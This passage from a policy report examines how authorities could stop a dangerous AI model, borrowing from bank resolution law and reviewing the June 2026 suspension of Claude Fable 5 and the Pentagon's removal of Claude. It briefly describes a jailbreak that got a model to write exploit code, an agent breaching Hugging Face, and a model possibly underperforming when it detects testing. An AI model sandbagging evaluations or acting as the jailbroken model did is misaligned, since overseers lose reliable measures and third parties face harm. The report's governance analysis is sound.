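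An empty top bucket with a higher surcharge, like the Basel Committee's, would affect profitable developers too, but probably only modestly. The FSB found that the bank reforms gave large banks a reason to shrink but did not change the overall pattern of a few very large banks and many smaller ones. A small surcharge would hardly affect a company growing as fast as Anthropic. If the buckets depended only on size, a developer would also gain nothing by helping its customers prepare for a stop.

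The charge should therefore depend on how hard the developer is to stop. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's costs must keep three months of bills in reserve, plus another month for every 10 per cent of its critical customers without a tested fallback. Each extra month adds $6.5 billion to the reserve and costs about $290 million a year in interest. If 60 per cent of critical customers lack a tested fallback, the extra reserve costs nearly $1.8 billion a year. Reducing the share to 10 per cent would save almost $1.5 billion, slightly more than the $1.3 billion that the developer in the earlier example gained by becoming harder to stop. The developer would then have a financial reason to keep an old model available or help a hospital connect to a rival.

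The schedule would need regular adjustment, because the value of being hard to stop grows with the developer's revenue. The authority would also have to choose which fallbacks to test. A developer that saves $290 million for every 10% of its critical customers that pass could afford to offer those customers large discounts for describing a weak fallback as a good one.

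## Who can order a stop, on what grounds and how fast

A developer with a cash reserve, a shutdown plan and customers with working fallbacks could still run a dangerous model for months if no official has clear authority to stop it. An official with that authority may be afraid to use it. American banking law addresses that fear by requiring supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. For the largest financial groups, the law leaves the decision to officials and requires many of them to agree.

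### Capital thresholds for banks

In the 1980s American supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, rules that remove much of the supervisors' choice once a bank runs short of capital. The rules use several ratios, and a bank that misses any of them drops a category. The table gives total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, except in the last row, which gives tangible equity (roughly, shareholders' money without items such as goodwill) as a share of all assets.

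| Category | Ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Supervisors must go further, for example by making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
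| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Supervisors must normally hand the bank to a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

A supervisor who closes a bank under these rules can point to the law, which removes some of the blame that Continental's directors threatened in 1982. The bank's managers also know in advance what will happen at each level. But capital falls late. A bank reports its ratios once a quarter, and the trouble may be a year old by the time bad loans have reduced them. The GAO concluded in 2011 that, because of this delay, the thresholds had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund.

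### Approvals for liquidating a financial group

Prompt corrective action applies to the bank itself, but Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act can reach its parent company. Title II is a special procedure for liquidating firms whose failure would threaten the financial system. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's directors (five governors and four directors when every seat is filled) must first recommend it in writing. For brokers and insurers, other agencies replace the FDIC at this stage. The Treasury secretary then consults the president and must find, among other things, that the company is in default or close to it, that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.

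If the company's directors object, the secretary asks a federal court in Washington for approval. The court considers the case in secret, and if it hasn't ruled within 24 hours, the takeover goes ahead. It may consider only whether the officials acted arbitrarily in finding that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default. MetLife's challenge to its designation, by comparison, took more than a year. An AI law could copy this very quick form of review.

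The number of approvals required is a drawback. Three Federal Reserve governors or two FDIC directors can block the procedure. That may be tolerable when a bank's problems build up over weeks, but it would work poorly for a model that had begun breaking into other companies' computers over a weekend.

### Why the plans went unused in 2023

At the end of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank had total capital of about 16 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, far above the 10 per cent needed for the top category. But rising interest rates had reduced the market value of its bonds, and its capital ratios did not reflect most of that fall. The unrecorded loss on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity was about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss on some other bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the following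 morning. California's regulator closed the bank that morning, and the 90-day timetable for a critically undercapitalised bank never began.

The bank had given the FDIC a living will only a few months earlier. The FDIC used ordinary tools, a receivership and a bridge bank, but officials also protected the uninsured depositors, who held more than nine-tenths of the deposits. According to *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026), that protection required a two-thirds vote of both boards and the agreement of the Treasury secretary, who must first consult the president. Officials got those approvals in a weekend, and Title II requires almost the same ones, so the voting rules alone can't explain why they didn't use it.

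Swiss officials likewise set aside their plan for winding up Credit Suisse and instead arranged its sale to UBS. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said afterwards that following the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage.

### Are officials too afraid to act?

Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks these choices were predictable and makes two arguments. The first is that the tools don't suit the problem. Resolution deals with one firm at a time, but in a panic depositors fear for every bank, and only a measure that covers the whole system, such as the Federal Reserve's emergency lending in March 2023, will calm them. Another problem with living wills is that they rely on ordinary bankruptcy. Zhang notes that in the half-century before the FDIC, winding up a failed bank took about six years, and depositors who knew this ran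 at the first sign of trouble.

Zhang also argues that an official in a crisis will almost never choose an untried procedure over a bailout that has worked before. Lobbyists are pressing for the bailout, and a mistake could eliminate millions of jobs. Each time officials avoid the procedure, investors have less reason to believe they will ever use it, and it remains untried when the next crisis comes.

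Zhang contrasts this with the FDIC's treatment of ordinary banks. The agency has dealt with 3,520 failures since 1933, and it can close a bank on Friday and have it running again on Monday. Zhang therefore proposes extending the resolution regime to firms just below the too-big-to-fail class, so that officials can practise when the stakes are lower.

The best reply is that March 2023 was a narrow test and that an unused plan can still be useful. Silicon Valley Bank's parent was too small to need a living will under Dodd-Frank, and it went into ordinary bankruptcy, without a rescue, a week after the bank failed. The FSB's review argued that the preparations gave Swiss officials a workable alternative to the sale of Credit Suisse. A government that can credibly threaten to wind up a bank at once should get better terms from a buyer. Officials have also been willing to use a new resolution procedure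 for the first time. In June 2017 the EU's Single Resolution Board sold Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, to Santander overnight for one euro, and wiped out its shareholders and junior bondholders.

However, Banco Popular also supports Zhang's argument, because markets were calm and a strong buyer was waiting. The point about useful alternatives is much weaker for AI. Selling Credit Suisse to UBS ended the danger the bank posed, but a dangerous model would still be dangerous under a new owner. An official who is afraid to stop a model therefore can't arrange a sale instead, and must choose between a full stop, a partial stop and letting the model run.

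Zhang's remedy applies well to AI. An AI authority that regularly ordered short, limited stops at smaller developers would have experienced staff, settled procedures and some court rulings before it had to act against a developer whose model half the country's hospitals used. The argument about panics also applies. If five developers' models share a fault, an authority that must build a separate case against each developer will be too slow, so its power should extend to every model with a stated ability or defect.

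### Powers over technology suppliers

Under DORA, one of the three European Supervisory Authorities acts as the lead overseer of each critical supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, Article 35 provides for a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion a year, that is at most $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million in total. The penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that cooperates but ignores the recommendations.

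Under Article 42, the supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation or explain why not, and the overseer can publish a refusal. National supervisors warn the banks and insurers that use the supplier. If a bank fails to deal with the risk, its supervisor can notify it that a decision may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, the supervisor can make the bank suspend its use of the service or end the contract. If both periods run their full length, the process takes four months. Each national supervisor decides for its own firms, so a French bank might have to stop using a service that a German one could keep.

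British regulators can act on the supplier directly. Section 312N of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, added in 2023, lets them direct a critical third party to do something or refrain from it. If the supplier breaks the rules, they can publicise the breach and, under section 312R, restrict or ban the services it provides to financial firms. They cannot fine it, so they have no sanction between publicity and those restrictions. Banning a big cloud company would hurt the banks at least as much as the supplier, so Zhang would expect regulators not to use that power.

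Both regimes cover only services to the financial sector. If Bexley's prescription checker ran on a cloud company that both had designated, neither the overseer nor the Bank of England could order the company to stop or continue serving the hospitals.

### Powers over AI models in December 2026

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over an AI model. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate the model first, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, and it can negotiate binding commitments instead of a withdrawal.

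Although the article uses the word "request", a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $81 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in October, 3 per cent is about $2.4 billion. If a fifth of that revenue came from the EU, losing those customers for three months would cost about $3.3 billion by the earlier estimate, so a developer that considered only the money would refuse and pay the fine. Few large companies would defy the Commission so openly, but the fine is too small to be relied on to make them comply.

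The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission therefore can't use Article 93 to halt a training run in California. If it removed a model from Europe, the model could remain available elsewhere.

The US government acted much faster in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models at 5.23 on a Friday afternoon, according to thezvi's *AI #173*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for controls on commercial technology, lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. Congress also exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review, so a developer would find it hard to argue,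 as MetLife did, that the government had acted arbitrarily.

This makes an export order quick, but Congress designed the power to keep technology from foreign rivals. It gives officials no obvious ground for stopping an American developer from training a model or letting its American staff use one. An order aimed at foreign users can also cut off American ones, because a developer that can't tell them apart may have to close the service to everyone.

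State laws mostly require disclosure. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives an agency a general power to halt a model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

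The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor may find a good reason to stop a model but cannot order a stop. The article also describes the administration's current practice as amounting to approval before release. Officials may therefore have more influence than any statute gives them, though without published grounds or a right of appeal.

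| Power | Who receives the order | What it can stop | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 42 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Their use of a supplier | Up to four months |
| UK critical third parties regime | The supplier | Its services to financial firms | No fixed waiting period |
| AI Act, Article 93 | The developer | A model's availability in the EU | Depends on the evaluation and any negotiation |
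| US export controls | The developer | Foreign access | Hours |
| SB 53 and the White House accord | Nobody | Nothing | – |

None of the powers in the table clearly covers a training run or a developer's internal use of its own model. These are the least disruptive activities to stop, because customers lose nothing at first.

### Amodei's proposal and the bills in Congress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a law that would fill this gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier. He still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

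Two of the principles include a power to stop. Under one, government agencies or licensed testers would examine each frontier model, and regulators could block its release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the authorities would have to follow clear procedures. The other, the pacing principle, would stop developers from training or releasing a model that had passed a set level of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by the Associated Press in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A qualified agency would set the levels, but Amodei suggests no values.

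The speed limit would apply without an order. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait. Safety work could continue in the meantime. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

An earlier Anthropic proposal, from June, would have let an agency block or withdraw models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal covered only developers that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would not have covered Bexley, or a reckless developer whose AI revenue and research spending were both below those thresholds.

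Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a similar step within hours. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. However, both companies decided for themselves when to delay, and either could resume when it liked.

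Three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. They are a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring a licence before release. None of the three would override stronger state laws, but a Senate draft in September would both let the federal government block models and pre-empt state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

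The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is closest to a pure stopping law. Under the bill, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

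The bill's definitions leave large gaps. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and brought in at least $500 million in the previous year, so a model released a month ago would normally fall outside it, however dangerous. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face. That breach began during structured testing and involved an unreleased model.

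A developer that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. By the earlier estimate, closing all of Anthropic's public service would cost the company about $180 million a day, nine times as much. To make compliance cheaper than defiance, the penalty would have to rise with the developer's revenue. The law should also let the authority directly order the companies that host the model to shut it down.

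None of these bills was law in early December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. They think it is unclear what form the party's work on AI will take. Democrats would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

### Choosing the trigger

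A law that lets an authority stop a model must also say when. Four kinds of trigger appear in these laws and proposals.

| Trigger | Speed | False alarms | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured capability | Can work before release, if testing starts during training | Many, because an ability may never do harm | High if the developer runs the tests |
| A serious incident | Slow, because the harm comes first | Few, though the model may not be the cause | High if the developer decides what to report |
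| A missed safeguard | Immediate once a deadline passes | Some, because a late audit doesn't make a model dangerous | Low if outsiders check the safeguard, high if a document is enough |
| An official's judgement | Hours | Hard to predict | Open to lobbying, and to developers who make a stop too costly |

A capability threshold is the closest AI equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. Like Silicon Valley Bank's ratio, it can be falsely reassuring because it measures the wrong thing. A developer might test a model without the tools that customers will give it, or a model might perform worse when it detects a test. An authority can reduce this problem by having its own testers try to get the best performance out of the model, but this takes time and skilled people.

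Incident reports come late even when developers send them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June, perhaps partly because the scope of the AI Act's reporting duty is unclear. A developer that fears a shutdown also has reason to read that duty narrowly. Protecting developers that report early from fines, and punishing concealment heavily, would help.

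Safeguard triggers can encourage developers to produce paperwork instead of better safeguards. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on thezvi, warns that a developer could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law and changes nothing. It claims that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another that it actually follows. The trigger should therefore depend on something an outsider can observe, such as whether a break-in team fails to steal the weights.

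The effect of a stop power also depends on what happens if the authority does nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which a federal body must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluation isn't finished in time. If release required a licence, a slow or frightened agency would leave the model unreleased. The hesitation that Zhang describes would then act as a safeguard, although developers would also face delays when the agency was short of staff. Licensing works much less well after release, because hospitals using the model would lose access if the agency did nothing and the licence expired.

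The June export order relied on officials' judgement. They acted within hours, so fear does not always prevent a stop, though it may have mattered less here partly because Anthropic's customers could return to its older models. If thezvi is right, the ground for the order was weak. The White House cited a way round the safeguards of one of the models, Claude Fable 5. According to thezvi, this amounted to asking the model to fix insecure code, and two older models found the same weaknesses. Officials then said the model could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Thezvi considers this impossible, because a model has to be able to find a flaw in order to repair it.

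Requiring more than one trigger reduces false alarms. Suppose one new model in fifty would do $1 trillion of harm if nobody stopped it. A capability test and an outside audit each raise an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are unrelated. If only one raises an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 6 per cent. If both do, it is 84 per cent. A stop that costs $50 billion is justified when that chance is above 5 per cent, so one alarm is enough. If customers are unprepared and a stop costs $200 billion, the chance must be above 20 per cent, so the authority has to wait for the second alarm. In practice the errors would overlap, because a developer that hides an ability from one examiner will probably hide it from the other, so the second alarm would add less information than in this example.

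The bank rules suggest dividing these decisions between fixed triggers and an official. Triggers can automatically set off the less disruptive steps. A model that passed a capability threshold could lose access to the developer's own systems until outsiders had tested it, and a failed security test could suspend training and new sales. A full withdrawal has too many consequences to leave to a formula, so one named official should be able to order it for 72 hours, on stated grounds. A board would have to vote to extend the order, and a court would have 24 hours to review the original order, as under Title II. The time limit would make the order easier to give, because the official would be risking three days of disruption instead of an indefinite stop.

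### Who would switch the model off

The developer is the obvious choice to receive a stop order, because its engineers know where the copies are and can stop one model while leaving the others running. But the engineers may delay because their company would lose revenue, or an intruder could lock them out. In either case, the authority needs someone else who can stop the model.

A cloud host can disconnect rented computers within minutes without the developer's help, but it may not know which of them run the dangerous model. If it closes the developer's whole account, it also shuts down the older model to which customers were about to move. Suppose Arden owns 4,000 of the 10,000 servers that run A2 for the public, rents 5,500 from a cloud company and has 500 in an isolated government data centre. The cloud company could stop just over half the service. To do so without shutting down Arden's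 other models, it would need an up-to-date list from Arden of which servers run which model. A host that owns shares in the developer, as Amazon does in Anthropic, has a financial reason to hesitate, so its duty to obey a stop order should be as strict as the developer's.

Ordering customers to stop using a model is the weakest way to shut it down altogether. If Arden's 20,000 customers received an order and 95 per cent obeyed within a day, 1,000 would still be using A2, and Arden's internal agents would be unaffected. DORA relies on customers because national supervisors have authority over banks but may have none over a supplier abroad. Customers do control the access they have given agents to their own systems, which the developer and the host may not. Even after Arden stops A2, only the hospital can cancel a key that an agent created in its appointments database.

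The authority should therefore notify all three at once. Arden would have an hour to confirm that A2 was off. The cloud company would then have to disconnect the listed servers, while customers cancelled the agents' keys. The law should protect the cloud company and the customers from breach-of-contract claims when they obey. If some of the servers are in another country, the authority will also need an agreement with that country's government, negotiated in advance because an hour is too short to reach one.

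## Testing the plan, and what real interruptions have shown

Arden would have an hour to confirm that A2 was off, but nobody can know whether an hour is enough until someone times it. Financial regulators already make banks and their suppliers rehearse several kinds of failure, but in these rehearsals the supplier normally tries to restore its service. An AI authority would need a different drill, in which the developer withdraws a model and keeps it off. Several real interruptions since 2024 suggest what such a drill would reveal.

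### How financial regulators test for failure

In a resolvability assessment, the Bank of England judges whether a large British bank could go through resolution with its critical functions still running. The bank assesses itself first. It must show that it would have enough money, that it could keep operating during restructuring, and that its managers could coordinate decisions and keep staff, customers and markets informed. The bank publishes a summary, and the Bank of England publishes its own findings. In the first assessment, in June 2022, the Bank of England examined eight banks and identified shortcomings at HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. In the second, in August 2024, it found none but still asked for improvements.

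An assessment like this can show whether a bank could quickly produce the information it would need in a crisis, such as a valuation of its loans or a forecast of its cash. It is weaker evidence of how people would behave under pressure, because much of it relies on documents and exercises that the bank prepared. An AI authority could run a similar check with little effort by asking Arden, without warning, for a list of every server running A2 and comparing the list with the cloud company's bills. If Arden needed three days or left out the government data centre, it would not be ready for a real order.

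The British rules for critical third parties require a supplier to test whether each important service could stay within its impact tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario. The supplier must also keep a playbook for handling incidents and rehearse it with a representative group of financial firms at least every two years. The joint exercise can expose mistakes that neither side would find alone, such as a supplier planning to send its warnings to an address that nobody at the bank reads. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that the regulators have promised a "proportionate" approach without explaining what this means in practice, so it is unclear how demanding the regulators will be.

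DORA's hardest test is threat-led penetration testing, which selected financial firms must undergo at least every three years. Specialists study who is likely to attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attacks on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, while only a small team inside the firm knows about the test. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the test together. A supplier that supports an important function may have to take part, and firms that use the same supplier can share one test of it.

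At an AI developer, a test of this kind would show whether an intruder could reach the weights and how long the security staff took to notice, but not whether a hospital could manage without the model. The secrecy is still worth copying, because if Arden's engineers know the date of a drill, they will make sure that nobody with an essential key is on holiday. Customers need more warning than the engineers, at least until their fallback has worked once, because a failed drill at a hospital could harm a patient.

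### A drill for withdrawing a model

The drill would measure how quickly the developer can stop the model, how well users manage without it, and how quickly the service can return. Each measure needs careful definition, because a developer could easily choose a definition that makes it look better prepared than it is.

| Measure | What to record | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to full stop | The time from receiving the order until the last copy in the drill stops answering | The developer counts only until it announces the shutdown |
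| Share of users moved | The users whose fallback is doing acceptable work, as a share of all users in the drill | A user counts as moved once connected, even if the answers are wrong |
| Failures of critical functions | Every critical service that exceeds its impact tolerance | An average hides the one hospital that failed |
| Time to restart | The time from permission to restart until the last user has a normal service | The developer counts only until the first users return |

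Suppose Arden withdraws A2 from 400 of its 20,000 customers, which takes 200 of the 10,000 public servers out of use. It stops 190 of them within 15 minutes. The other ten run for another five hours because they are in the isolated government data centre, and the only person with access is in a meeting. Arden could truthfully report that it stopped 95 per cent of the servers in 15 minutes, but the time to full stop is more than five hours. If A2 were breaking into other computers, the ten servers still running would matter most.

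The plan predicted that 1,000 of the 20,000 customers would find their programs no longer worked properly on A1. A random sample of 400 should include about 20 of them, enough to show whether the prediction is roughly right. But the sample is a poor way to find problems among the 30 critical users, because it has about a 55 per cent chance of including none of them. Arden should therefore test all 30, one at a time, with trained people ready to take over.

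A small drill also can't show whether the fallback has enough capacity for every customer. Arden needs only 120 servers to run A1 for 400 customers, but 6,000 to run it for all its customers. It would have to test all 6,000 separately, for instance by sending artificial requests to A1 at night. The authority could meanwhile collect some evidence from the planned withdrawals that already happen when developers retire old models, which they do regularly after giving customers notice. A developer could report how many customers were still using the old model on its last day, how many of their programs then failed, and how long the customers took to repair them.

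### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to an AI model for the first time, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The suspension was an unplanned test, and the closest thing to a full-scale drill so far.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

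On Friday 12 June at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

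One user happened to measure how long the stop took. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9.57 p.m. Washington time, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived, and returned an error at 9.59. Anthropic's status page had announced the suspension at 8.50 p.m., as recorded in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), so the announcement came more than an hour before the shutdown was complete. Willison's figure is only a minimum, because he tested a single account.

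Other companies also had to act. Amazon's cloud business told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Almost six and a half hours after Willison lost access, Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests on to AI models, posted a notice that Fable 5 requests were failing, as Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows. Some users who reached the model through Netlify may have seen their programs fail overnight without knowing why.

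Willison could follow the error message's instruction to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but an unattended program would have stopped unless its programmer had prepared for the error. Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, suggests searching model names, aliases and routing rules for references to the suspended models. Some software automatically adopts the newest model, so a business could have begun relying on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to. The law firm also warned that customers might have to check their own validation rules and contracts before switching to Opus 4.8.

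It is unclear how well Opus 4.8 coped with the extra users. A log kept by IsDown (2026) records elevated errors on it at 10.03 p.m., four minutes after Willison's access ended. On 16 June about a tenth of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed for more than half an hour, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Displaced users may not have caused these errors, since Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes similar trouble on 6 June, before Fable 5 was released. After more errors on 23 June, TNW's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not published the cause. A proper drill would record the load on the fallback model, which would show whether displaced users had overloaded it.

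### The pressure to restore access

Security researchers organised the most visible campaign. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The signatories sent it to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director on the first Sunday of the suspension, according to SC Media. They wrote that the models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the jailbreak allowed only secure code review. By Tuesday the letter had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The researchers feared that developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on, while Chinese developers and state-backed hackers kept theirs.

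The European Union was meanwhile seeking guaranteed access to Mythos for cyber defence, according to TNW's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Anthropic had its own reasons to hurry. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove observes that the risk of the government turning off its models might have interfered with the sale. Customers deciding whether to wait or rebuild their software could look at betting markets. Kalshi put the chance of Fable 5 returning before July at 68 per cent, and Polymarket put it at 71 per cent.

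None of these accounts gives a number for failed services or lost money. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, describes Asian and European businesses as locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days with no recourse. This overstates the interruption, because the businesses could still use Anthropic's other models. The security researchers had a stronger complaint, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities, but they also gave no count of the flaws that went unrepaired.

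On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning the next day, first on Anthropic's own services and later through the cloud companies. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government trusted its users. An authority might also restore access to trusted users first after a real emergency, but only if the danger came from malicious users, since trustworthy customers would be no protection against a model that broke into computers on its own.

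Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and some users complained that the model now refused basic questions about biology. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance, and Anthropic planned to charge separately for it after a week. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that the company extended subscribers' access to 12 July after a backlash, and that an engineer said the model would return to standard plans when "capacity allows". The first users regained access in about a day, but a return to the old terms took much longer.

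The stop may have prevented very little harm. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the security researchers who signed the letter made much the same argument. The government could reply that the order had at least produced a better safeguard, which its own testers examined before the model returned.

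The June 2026 recall was an easy test of whether a model can be stopped, because Fable 5 was only three days old. Nearly every customer must have had some way of working without it the week before, and nobody had had time to dismiss the staff or dismantle the software it might replace. Anthropic objected in its statement to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the number of people a model reaches is a poor measure of how much they depend on it. Withdrawing Opus 4.8 would have been harder, and withdrawing every Claude model would have left customers with no fallback from the same company. The officials' willingness to act in June is therefore weak evidence that they would halt a model that hospitals had relied on for two years.

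They could make a stop even less disruptive by acting before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Other customers had to wait, but none lost a service they were already using.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon had months to stop using Claude and apparently still found it difficult. Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for use on classified networks, according to Capacity (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

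On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology, but gave them six months to phase it out, as Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* explains. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply-chain risk. His department's chief information officer then ordered its removal within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

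Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude varied widely. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* suggested that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but that retraining users takes much longer. An official quoted in Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers* expected the transition to take more than a month. Users inside the department told Capacity that replacing Claude in all their work could take up to 18 months. A contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that recertifying systems could take months.

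The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. A technician can connect a new model in an afternoon, but someone must then approve the whole system for secret information, and analysts must learn how the new model's mistakes differ from the old one's. Officials who had ordered the removal also had reason to play down the difficulty, while users who preferred Claude had reason to exaggerate it. Either way, a drill that timed only the connection of the new model would miss most of the work.

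Replacements were available. The department had approved OpenAI and xAI for classified work, and Google was introducing its Gemini tools on unclassified networks first. But one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Air Force Times found that some military users were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. Customers who expect a withdrawal to be temporary have little reason to invest in a fallback, so an authority that intends it to be permanent needs to say so early.

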